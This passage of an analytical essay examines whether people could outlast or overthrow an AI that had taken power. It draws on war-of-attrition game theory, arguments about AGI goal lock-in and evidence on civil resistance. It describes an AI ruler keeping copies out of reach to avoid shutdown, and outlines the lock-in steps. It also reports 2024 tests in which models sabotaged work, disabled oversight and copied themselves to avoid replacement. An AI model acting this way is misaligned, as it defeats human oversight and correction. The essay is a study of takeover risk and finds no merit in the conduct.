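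People who had just lived under an AI ruler would have even stronger reasons to switch it off. An AI that expected this would be fighting for its survival, even if it did not care about ruling, so it would resemble the white Rhodesians more than the Americans in Vietnam. Most Rhodesian settlers could move abroad. An AI might be able to do the same if it could keep copies somewhere people could not reach. Otherwise, it would have more to lose than any occupier that went home.

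### When one side may never concede

Game theorists study contests of this kind as a war of attrition, in which each of two sides suffers losses every year it stays in, and the first to quit gives up the prize. In the version in Myatt's *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (2005), a side's choice depends only on the value it places on the prize divided by its yearly losses. This ratio is the holding-out time from the opening example, 6 years for the occupier and 20 for the insurgents.

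The basic game does not guarantee that the insurgents win. It has many equilibria, meaning pairs of plans in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. In one, the occupier plans to fight forever, so the insurgents quit at once. In another, the insurgents plan to fight forever, so the occupier quits. In both cases, the side that threatens to fight forever loses nothing by it, because the other side never tests the threat.

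In another equilibrium, both sides quit at random, and the stronger side tends to quit sooner. Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson (1989), in *Reputation and Patience in the “War of Attrition”*, chose among these equilibria by supposing that each side might, with some small probability, be following a fixed "irrational" strategy. For some choices of these strategies, only one equilibrium remains, in which the weaker side concedes immediately.

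Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, analysed a related game in which two sides divide something valuable. Each side may be an obstinate player, who demands a fixed share and never accepts less. An ordinary player can pretend to be obstinate, and the pretence becomes more convincing the longer it holds out. The results of older bargaining models depended heavily on who made offers and how quickly, according to lecture notes by Levin (2006), also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*. Abreu and Gul showed that these details stop mattering when both sides can make offers often.

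#### Working the example

This example uses the stakes of 12 and 200 and the yearly costs of 2 and 10, and assumes that each side has a 1 per cent chance of being obstinate. The solution has three steps.

The first step is to find how fast each side must give in to keep the other undecided between waiting and quitting. The insurgents lose 10 a year by waiting and would gain 200 if the occupier gave in, so waiting is just worthwhile for them if the occupier gives in at a rate of 10 ÷ 200, or 5 per cent a year. The occupier loses 2 a year and would gain 12, so the insurgents must give in at 2 ÷ 12, or about 17 per cent a year.

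Next, work out how long each side would take to convince the other that it is obstinate. Only ordinary players ever give in, so each year without a concession makes obstinacy look more likely. The time until it looks certain is

years to certainty = ln(1 ÷ chance of being obstinate) ÷ yearly rate of giving in.

This comes to 28 years for the insurgents and 92 for the occupier.

Finally, the two sides must reach certainty at the same moment. Suppose that the insurgents got there first, in year 28. An ordinary occupier would then see no point in continuing and would quit. The insurgents would see this coming and would refuse to give in during the months before, so they could no longer be giving in at the steady rate the first step requires. The slower side therefore has to catch up, and it can do so only by conceding at the very start with a large enough probability:

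chance of conceding at once = 1 − (chance of being obstinate × e^(own rate × other side's years to certainty)).

The probability that the occupier concedes at once is 1 − 0.01 × e^(0.05 × 27.6), or 96 per cent. If it does not, the insurgents should raise their estimate of the probability that it is obstinate from 1 per cent to 25 per cent, and both sides then fight on for up to 28 years.

These are Abreu and Gul's formulas, with yearly cost divided by stake in place of the impatience in their model. The result also agrees with Kornhauser and colleagues, because the occupier becomes more likely to concede at once as obstinacy becomes rarer. If each side has a 0.1 per cent chance of being obstinate, the chance that the occupier concedes at once is 99 per cent.

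Now suppose that the occupier has a 50 per cent chance of being obstinate, with both sides' stakes and costs unchanged. That chance would rise to certainty in 14 years, while the insurgents' would still take 28. The insurgents are now the slower side, so they have a 90 per cent chance of conceding at once.

In the table below, the insurgents always have a stake of 200 and a yearly cost of 10.

| Occupier's stake and yearly cost | Chance that occupier is obstinate | Chance that insurgents are obstinate | Who concedes at once, and how likely |
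|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 2 | 1% | 1% | Occupier, 96% |
| 12 and 2 | 25% | 1% | Neither; both give in gradually |
| 12 and 2 | 50% | 1% | Insurgents, 90% |
| 12 and 2 | 50% | 50% | Occupier, 38% |
| 12 and 0.1 | 1% | 1% | Insurgents, 98% |
| 200 and 2 | 1% | 1% | Insurgents, 97% |

In this example, most people facing an AI ruler would do better to stop fighting if they thought there was more than about a 25 per cent chance that it would never give in, and if the AI thought it very unlikely that they were obstinate themselves.

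People could improve their position by being obstinate too, or by seeming so. In the fourth row each side has an even chance of being obstinate, and the occupier is again more likely to concede at the start. But in a quarter of such contests both sides are obstinate, and neither ever gives in. The outcome then depends on which side can destroy the other or which first runs out of what it needs to continue, and no longer on how willing each side is to go on. Rhodesia's government was close to obstinate and still had to settle when it could not get fuel.

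In the last two rows, the ruler holds out without being unusually stubborn. In the fifth, it has a modest stake, but ruling is almost no burden to it. Its holding-out time is 120 years, and the insurgents concede almost as surely as they would against a fanatic. A light burden also let Indonesia stay in East Timor, and the United States in Haiti, for so long. An AI that could watch and police people with few resources would be in the same position. In the sixth row, the ruler has as much at stake as its subjects, as an AI might if losing power meant being switched off.

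#### What the game assumes

In the game, conceding is final, but the Vietnamese communists and the Lithuanians both stopped fighting and later got what they wanted. People living under an AI ruler could also stop fighting and wait. But waiting helps only if something changes later, and an AI ruler might remove most of the usual sources of change.

Both sides also have to know the odds. Myatt shows that if each side's stake is private, a side that looks weaker beforehand will almost always quit at once, even when it cares more. If that is right, an AI ruler would gain a lot from appearing unwilling to give in, and people would gain from appearing ungovernable. An AI might also be able to prove its resolve, while a human ruler can only assert it. MacAskill thinks that future methods for reading an AI's internal workings could let two countries check that each other's systems would obey a treaty.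 The same methods could show people that an AI ruler would never give in, or that it was bluffing.

Finally, an AI that never lost interest in ruling would not necessarily be obstinate in this sense. It could want power as much in its thousandth year as in its first and still give it up if the losses from keeping it came to outweigh the benefits.

### The case that AI rule could last indefinitely

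Before the recent progress in AI, writers were already asking how long a tyranny could last. In extracts from a book chapter that Econlib (2005) published, the economist Bryan Caplan noted that the main totalitarian governments did not last long. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China loosened its controls after Mao. Caplan asked whether such governments are inherently short-lived or whether this was just luck.

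Caplan thought the answer depended on succession. A totalitarian state survives if each generation of leaders believes in it as firmly as the last. But a state with freer rivals has to let its future leaders learn from those rivals or fall behind, and what the leaders learn may weaken their faith. He concluded that the main dangers were technology that solved the problem of succession and political movement towards a world government, which would have no rivals. He was writing about human dictators, but an AI that ruled the world would have no succession problem and no rivals from the start.

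In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would appear within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. A "highly simplified calculation" in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent. Both sources make clear that their figures are guesses. The figures also allow for the possibility that such a government never appears, so the chance that one would last, once it existed, must be higher.

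Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world with one decision-making agency at the top, and one of his examples is a superintelligent machine. He wrote that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technology let it stop challenges from within. This is partly true by definition, because he counts a ruler as a singleton only if it can prevent any threat to its supremacy. It is unclear whether a real AI ruler would have that much control. Bostrom mentioned that wider use of cryptography might make some kinds of singleton harder to establish.

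#### Copying the ruler's goals

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the most detailed case in *AGI and Lock-in*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do roughly whatever people can. By lock-in they mean an event after which far fewer outcomes remain likely than before. MacAskill summarises their mechanism using a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution forever:

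1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement, such as control over all military and police machines.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check whether the AGIs now in charge have drifted from their purpose.

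MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. An AI ruler could use the same procedure to preserve its own goals. It would have an exact record of what the founder wanted that could also answer questions, which no dynasty or party has had.

The first step is the hardest because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, nobody yet knows how to specify an AI's goals reliably, train them into a system, or check which goals it has ended up with. An AI ruler that built a more capable successor would face this problem itself. It might also be unable to follow a much cleverer successor's reasoning well enough to notice that the successor's goals had drifted. Caplan's problem of succession would then return in a new form. A ruler with no rivals could avoid the problem by never building a successor, but it would remain less capable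 than it could be.

MacAskill adds that a ruler would not need a permanent solution at the start. It might secure its power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He also expects fewer surprises over time, because new inventions have often upset governments and there may eventually be few left to make.

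An AI ruler can rule indefinitely only if its risk of falling keeps shrinking. Suppose the first period lasts ten years, each later one is twice as long, and the ruler has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each. It then has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or more than 10,000 years, but it will fall eventually. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the chance of never falling is about 81 per cent. People living under the ruler would hardly notice the difference, since its rule could far outlast any human plan in both cases.

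The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias) that even a power that dominated the Earth would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so "forever" is the wrong word. He may be right, but a limit that distant would hardly help people trying to outlast the ruler.

All these arguments assume that an AI's goals can stay fixed, and the evidence on current systems is thin. Salib and Goldstein describe two studies from December 2024 in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models made subtle mistakes on purpose, tried to disable the mechanisms overseeing them, or copied what they believed to be their own files to another computer. These artificial tests, each lasting a single task or conversation, are some evidence that an AI can act to protect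 its goals when it sees a threat to them. They do not show how steadily it would hold those goals through decades of rule, which would involve repeated retraining and periods when nobody threatened it.

### Other goals, factions and bargains

The simplest reply to the lock-in argument is that an AI with other goals would rule only as a means to them, and it could pursue them in other ways. An AI that wanted to do science or build machines in space would be diverting resources from that work to govern people. If resistance forced it to divert enough, it would have a reason to stop ruling.

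This reply works only if ruling takes a large share of the AI's resources, and MacAskill expects advanced AI to bring explosive economic growth. A police force that takes a tenth of the ruler's resources today would take a thousandth once the economy had grown a hundredfold. Competing goals also give a ruler a reason to spend fewer resources on governing, which it can do without leaving. It could let people run their own towns and step in only when they threatened it. That might make life under it much better, but it would also make ruling easier to sustain, so the AI would stay longer.

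An AI that had learned to seek control because control was useful might also keep seeking it after control stopped being useful. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to collect apples in a simple game with monsters, where it could also pick up shields for protection. When the researchers moved it to a version without monsters, it kept collecting shields, which were now useless. The system was very simple, so the experiment only illustrates the possibility.

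#### Several AIs

An AI ruler might be a group of systems, and groups can split. Salib and Goldstein note that if two rival groups of people each built an AI that faithfully served their interests, the AIs would be in conflict too. Even copies of one AI might diverge as they learned from different work, which is presumably why Finnveden and his co-authors want the original to check the copies.

A split among ruling AIs might not help people unless it was over whether to keep ruling them. The Portuguese captains ended the wars in Africa because they bore the burden of fighting them. AIs competing over who should rule might instead take more from people to support their side of the contest. But the weaker of two factions could offer people better treatment in return for their help. It is hard to say which is more likely, and a ruling AI could prevent splits by having its copies check one another,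 which no human elite has been able to do.

#### What a bargain would need

Salib and Goldstein offer a different way out, meant for the period before any takeover. They think that people and advanced AIs are heading for a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. AIs could then trade with people, for example by supplying a cure for a disease in exchange for computing power. Each trade would benefit both sides, and the prospect of many more would make peace worth more than victory.

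They do not think the two sides could sign an agreement not to destroy each other, because if one side broke it, the other would not survive to sue. They also doubt that people could credibly promise not to switch AIs off, since nothing would make people keep that promise as AIs grew more capable.

After a takeover, the AI would control the courts, and people would have to rely on its promises. Trade could still give it a reason to keep them if people had something it wanted and could not get more easily by force. Salib and Goldstein argue that this might remain true for longer than many expect, because of comparative advantage. Even if an AI did every job better than people, it would gain by spending its time where its lead was greatest and paying people to do the rest. But a ruler can also make people work without paying them properly, as colonial governments often did. Trade protects people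 best when the work depends on their goodwill. It would not protect them at all if feeding and housing them cost more than their work was worth.

Abreu and Gul's model suggests another reason to bargain. Their obstinate player insists on a fixed share, which need not be everything, and demanding a larger share weakens a player's position. Suppose that people insist on half of what is in dispute, that both sides are equally patient and that each has a 1 per cent chance of being obstinate. An AI that demanded 90 per cent would back down at once with a probability of 97 per cent. If it demanded 60 per cent, the probability would fall to 60 per cent, because people lose more by holding out when they are offered two-fifths than when they are offered a tenth.

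An AI ruler that did not age might well be more patient than the people it ruled, and patience would help it. When obstinacy is very rare and each side has many possible demands to choose from, the two sides' shares are inversely proportional to how fast they discount the future. If people discounted it by 3 per cent a year and the AI by 1 per cent, the AI would get three-quarters.

A bargain of this sort is probably the best that people could get by holding out against an AI with a high stake but some flexibility. The AI would have to be sure that the people it released would not switch it off later, and Salib and Goldstein think people cannot credibly promise that. It might therefore agree to share a great deal of wealth and freedom while keeping the power to defend itself.

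### Whether people would go on resisting

In the game, the insurgents are one player that lasts as long as the ruler does. In reality, the people who lost their freedom would die, and their descendants would have to decide whether they still wanted it back.

Human history is somewhat encouraging, because the will to resist can be passed down and harsh rule can also create it again in each generation. The FLN began its revolt 124 years after France invaded Algeria, so none of the rebels could remember an independent country. In 1999, most Timorese voters rejected Indonesian rule, including many who had never known another government.

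But these people had a religion or a memory of national schools that preserved a separate identity, and some had foreign governments that kept their claims open. The Soviet Union met little resistance where it had opened the first schools. An AI ruler could control every school and perhaps most of what anyone read or watched. It would also leave exiles with nowhere to go.

MacAskill thinks a ruler could control even what its subjects want. Most new minds in such a world would probably be AIs, whose desires their makers could choose, and sufficiently advanced technology might allow the same choice for human children. He therefore thinks the population of a future dictatorship would more likely support its ruler than secretly hate it, "because they will have been designed to do so", and the ruler would not need to watch them. Nobody can now choose what human beings will want, and a ruler that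 only wanted people out of its way might never develop the ability.

A ruler could also weaken resistance by being easy to live with. Hechter argued that people can accept foreign rulers who govern fairly, and Bostrom imagined a superintelligent ruler that enforced a few conditions in the background and was almost invisible in daily life. Mack expected an outside enemy to unite people only when they all felt threatened. Few people would risk their lives to remove a ruler they rarely noticed, even if it had permanently taken away their power to decide their own future.

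An AI's resolve would therefore last longer than its subjects', because it could store its goals and check itself against them, while people would have to persuade each new generation that freedom was worth the sacrifice. The Lithuanians who waited regained their independence because Stalin died and the Soviet Union eventually fell apart. If the ruler never aged, parents would find it harder to explain to their children why the next forty years should be different.

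## What could end AI rule if its will never failed

An AI ruler that never lost its will could still fall, as Rhodesia's government did, if it ran short of something essential. People would have the most power over it if it needed their work.

### What the ruler needs from people

If an AI ruler needed people to run its power stations and repair its computers, its aim would be coercive, and people could defeat it if enough of them refused to work. If it needed only land, energy and machines that other machines could maintain, its aim would be brute-force, and people's determination would count for little. The gap Sullivan found between the two kinds of aim could be larger for an AI, since even an army that only wants territory depends on its soldiers' willingness to fight.

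A ruler that needs people may still outlast their strike, because they may need it more. In an invented example, an AI loses a fifth of its computers each year without human repairs, and needs half of them to stay in control. It could last about three years. If it also ran the farms and lorries, people who stopped working might run out of food within months, and their strike would fail. The strike might succeed if they could feed themselves. Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, made a similar point about human rulers, arguing that a community is better able to resist without violence if it can feed and shelter itself without much outside help. He also thought telephones and short-wave radio helped resistance more than television, which carries messages only one way.

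### Rulers who depend on consent

Martin was reviewing the work of Gene Sharp, an American political scientist whose theory many protest movements have adopted. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp (1990) argued that rulers have no power of their own but draw it from six sources: their authority, the number of people who obey them, the skills of those people, the habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on cooperation. Even punishment requires police and soldiers to carry it out, and it works only if the people punished become willing to obey again.

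Refusal must therefore be widespread and continue despite punishment. Sharp thought this required independent organisations, such as churches, trade unions and town councils. A ruler who has destroyed these organisations can deal with people one at a time.

According to the Satyagraha Foundation's *The Technique of Nonviolent Action*, a ruler whose soldiers and officials have stopped obeying becomes "simply another man", even if his army's equipment and the country's factories are undamaged. An AI that operated the equipment and factories directly could still use them.

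In 1975, Lipsitz and Kritzer raised two exceptions to Sharp's theory, which McGuinness (1993) reports in *Gene Sharp's theory of power*. A ruler who wants only the land or resources of a thinly populated country can drive out or kill its few inhabitants. In a crowded country, an occupier with enough personnel to outnumber the population can control people without their cooperation. McGuinness adds that such a ruler would still need the cooperation of its own subjects or supporters. Human occupiers have never escaped that need, but an AI might, by running copies of itself in as many machines as it could build.

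Sharp wrote that the effect of refusing to cooperate depends partly on how much the rulers need what their subjects supply, so his theory does not imply that people could always bring down an AI ruler.

Summy (1994), in *Nonviolence and the case of the extremely ruthless opponent*, concluded that a ruler's dependence on the resisters matters more than the ruler's cruelty. He argued that nonviolent resistance can defeat even the cruellest ruler, but not one who neither needs the resisters nor feels any kinship with them, unless a third party can provide the missing connection. When prisoners in the Soviet labour camps at Vorkuta went on strike in 1953, some of their Russian guards sympathised, smuggled in supplies and carried leaflets between camps. The strike collapsed after the authorities brought in soldiers who did not speak Russian. Machine guards could understand the prisoners' language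 and still feel no sympathy for them.

### The record of civil resistance

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) provides the best-known evidence that refusal works. It compared major violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, and found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. A later count in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) covers campaigns to remove a national government, drive out an occupier or win independence, and treats a campaign as a success only if it achieved its aim within a year of its peak.

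| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Full success, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
| Failure, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
| Full success since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

Stephan and Chenoweth think nonviolent campaigns do better because more people are willing to join them. Violence against unarmed people can also backfire by turning a government's own supporters against it. Soldiers and officials have less to fear from changing sides when the other side is not trying to kill them. In Serbia in 2000, for example, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. Chenoweth and Shay also found in *Updating nonviolent campaigns* that nonviolent campaigns suffer far fewer deaths per head than armed ones. In the holding-out calculation, this means nonviolent resisters lose less each year, so the same stake should let them continue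 longer.

#### The decline since 2010

Nonviolent campaigns succeeded up to 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s, nearly twice the rate since 2010. To explain the decline, Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the campaigns than on governments becoming cleverer. At its peak, the average campaign drew 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3 per cent after 2010. Later campaigns also relied more on demonstrations and less on strikes, which disrupt a government more, and more of them had a violent fringe. They organised online, which let them gather crowds quickly but made it easier for governments to watch them and pick out their leaders.

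Movements that demand democracy have done even worse. According to the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, about 90 per cent of them have been defeated since 2010. The table covers a different group of campaigns, so the figures need not conflict.

Chenoweth may be right about the campaigns, but their weaknesses are hard to separate from what governments do to them. People may choose a march over a strike, or stay at home, because they know the police are watching. An AI ruler could probably watch everyone far more closely than any government of the 2010s could.

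#### Whether nonviolence really does better

In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) re-analysed the 323 campaigns in Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book. He suspected that the data left out many failed nonviolent campaigns, because a failed protest movement may leave little trace, unlike a failed insurgency, which leads to deaths and news coverage. An earlier critic, Lehoucq, had listed 13 missing campaigns in South America. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded.

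The book's most detailed analyses covered just 134 campaigns, and Dworschak found that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign would, on average, overturn the main result. He also found that in three of the eight analyses the effect of nonviolence was not statistically significant by itself, although the book's table marked it as highly significant. According to a footnote, the marks referred to nonviolence and the number of participants taken together. Combining them makes some sense, because if nonviolence works by attracting more people, comparing only campaigns of the same size hides part of its effect.

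Anisin (2020), in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance*, added omitted and nineteenth-century cases and put the nonviolent success rate at 48 per cent, not far below the original figure. The harshest criticism comes from Crabtree and Holbein (2026), who concluded in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* that the data provide no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective than violent ones. They stressed that they had not shown nonviolence to backfire. Chenoweth and Stephan evidently disagree. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists their joint working paper from August 2026, "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong".

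The two-to-one advantage now looks doubtful as an estimate of the effect of nonviolence itself. Even if it were accurate, we could learn little from it about an AI ruler. Unarmed campaigns won largely because people on the ruler's side stopped cooperating, which couldn't happen to an AI with no people on its side.

The results for excluded groups support the same conclusion. *Resistance is not futile* (2026) found that campaigns made up only of ethnic groups shut out of power succeeded less often than those made up only of privileged groups, though they still did better without violence than with it. Under an AI ruler, all humans might be shut out of power.

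### Governments that stop needing their people

People could lose their power to refuse without any AI seizing control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments serve people partly because they need them. Besides voting, citizens do the work, pay taxes and serve in the army. A government has a reason to build schools if it wants skilled workers, and to give soldiers rights if it wants them to fight willingly. Even a totalitarian state needs guards, who might refuse an order.

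Each of these reasons weakens as AI takes over the work. A government could live on taxes from AI companies and police its citizens with machines. It might also detect and stop unrest before a protest grows. This could happen without anyone intending it, because companies that keep slow human managers lose business to those that don't, and governments adopt AI for fear of falling behind others.

In one version of this future, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose their influence. In a worse version, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI systems make more profitable use of them. Even very cruel societies in the past tended to collapse if they stopped meeting basic human needs, because they ran on human labour. A society that ran on AI might survive without meeting those needs.

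The nearest existing examples are rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources. They depend less on taxing their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. *Position* (2026), a paper that accepts the argument, proposes taxing AI use before governments lose their reason to do so. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states where most citizens live in "abject poverty". That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which better illustrate relative disempowerment because their citizens are mostly well off by world standards but have little say in how they are governed.

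The proposed tax also has the drawback of making governments dependent on AI revenue. Kulveit and colleagues warn that when a state hands out wealth created by AI, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

Norway is a partial counterexample. It became rich from oil, which gave the government a large income that did not come from taxpayers, yet it remained a democracy, probably because institutions such as its elections and courts were already strong when the oil was found. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Every government so far has needed its citizens for at least one of these, so the argument has never been tested directly.

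*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios, which all assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. But a society in which most people had lost their incomes might not be stable enough to keep chip factories and power grids running. Such a breakdown would slow AI down only while it still needed those people.

If control slipped away like this, there might be no ruler to outlast. France could leave Algeria because a French government could decide to leave. If thousands of companies and governments had each handed over a little control to keep up with the others, nobody could give it all back.

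### How much AI needs people in late 2026

AI still depends on people for most of the physical work that keeps it running. People build, wire and repair data centres, and maintain the power stations and grids that supply them. The most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which use machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The factories and ASML both rely on specialised suppliers in many countries. If everyone stopped doing this work tomorrow, the power would probably fail long before the chips wore out.

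This dependence protects people from a takeover now, but an AI that planned to take control could wait until machines did the work. It also would not need everyone's help. If it needed only one person in a hundred, it could pay those people well or threaten their families. Each of them would have to guess whether the others would hold out, as Afghan soldiers had to in 2021.

People might also misjudge how long their bargaining power would last. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do everything. If the real economy behaved like this, the people who repair data centres could earn more than ever shortly before they were no longer needed.

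#### Surviving and regaining control

Researchers at RAND examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they found that AI was unlikely at the time to wipe out humanity on its own. They thought it could cause great devastation if someone programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. A RAND scientist argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing everyone would be harder than many people believe.

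AI has become much more capable since RAND published the study in 2025, so the study's conclusions about AI at that time are a weak guide to what AI could do now. But people are still numerous and live almost everywhere. An AI that killed them before it could maintain its own machines would soon stop running.

However, an AI ruler could leave billions of people alive but powerless. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review by experts from many countries, warns that AI systems acting on their own make it harder for people to intervene and limit the damage, and that the risk of losing control remains, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) focuses on warning signs. Early warning is useful because people can do most about a failing system while they still run the power stations and repair shops, and each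 job they hand over makes a later refusal less effective.

### Sanctuary, allies and a breakdown at the centre

In earlier wars, the weak side could often retreat across a border. The Taliban had Pakistan, and Rhodesia's guerrillas had Mozambique. If an AI ruled the whole world, there would be no border to cross. It might not watch deserts or mountains it had no use for, and some people could perhaps live there undisturbed. But the Taliban used Pakistan to recruit and supply an army, which people could not do if their safety depended on going unnoticed.

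Surveillance would also make it harder to hide among other people. Lithuania's partisans survived for years because the Soviet police could not watch every farm, but an AI with enough cameras and microphones could. If it also controlled communications, people might have no safe way to learn how many others wanted to resist.

If an AI ruled the whole world, its opponents could have no outside allies, except perhaps another AI that had escaped its control. If it ruled only part of the world, rival governments would have reasons to shelter its opponents and refuse to recognise its rule, as foreign governments did for East Timor and the Baltic states. Those rivals might also have AI systems of their own. Whether the AI ruled everywhere could therefore matter more to people hoping to be freed than how determined it was.

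Of these conditions, a breakdown at the centre, like those in Moscow and Jakarta, is the most likely to remain possible under AI rule, because it does not require people to be strong. A split among the ruling AIs, a successor with different goals or a technical fault might cause one.

The stored copies in the lock-in arguments would protect the ruler against a fire or an attack, but identical copies share the same flaws, so an error that disabled one could disable them all. The ruler could guard against that by running several different systems, but these would be more likely to disagree, and a disagreement could split the government. A very capable AI might make both risks small, but it is hard to see how it could be certain of removing them for thousands of years.

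People would also have to be able to use the breakdown. They would need some organisation of their own, as the Lithuanians had in 1990, when their republic already had borders, ministries and an elected parliament that could declare independence. They would also need the skills to keep themselves alive, because if the AI had run the farms and the water supply, its failure could cause famine before they had gained their freedom. The ruler would have every reason to stop them from organising and little reason to teach them those skills. They might also have very little time. The Soviet Union took years to collapse, while an AI might restart from a backup within hours, before most people knew that it had stopped.
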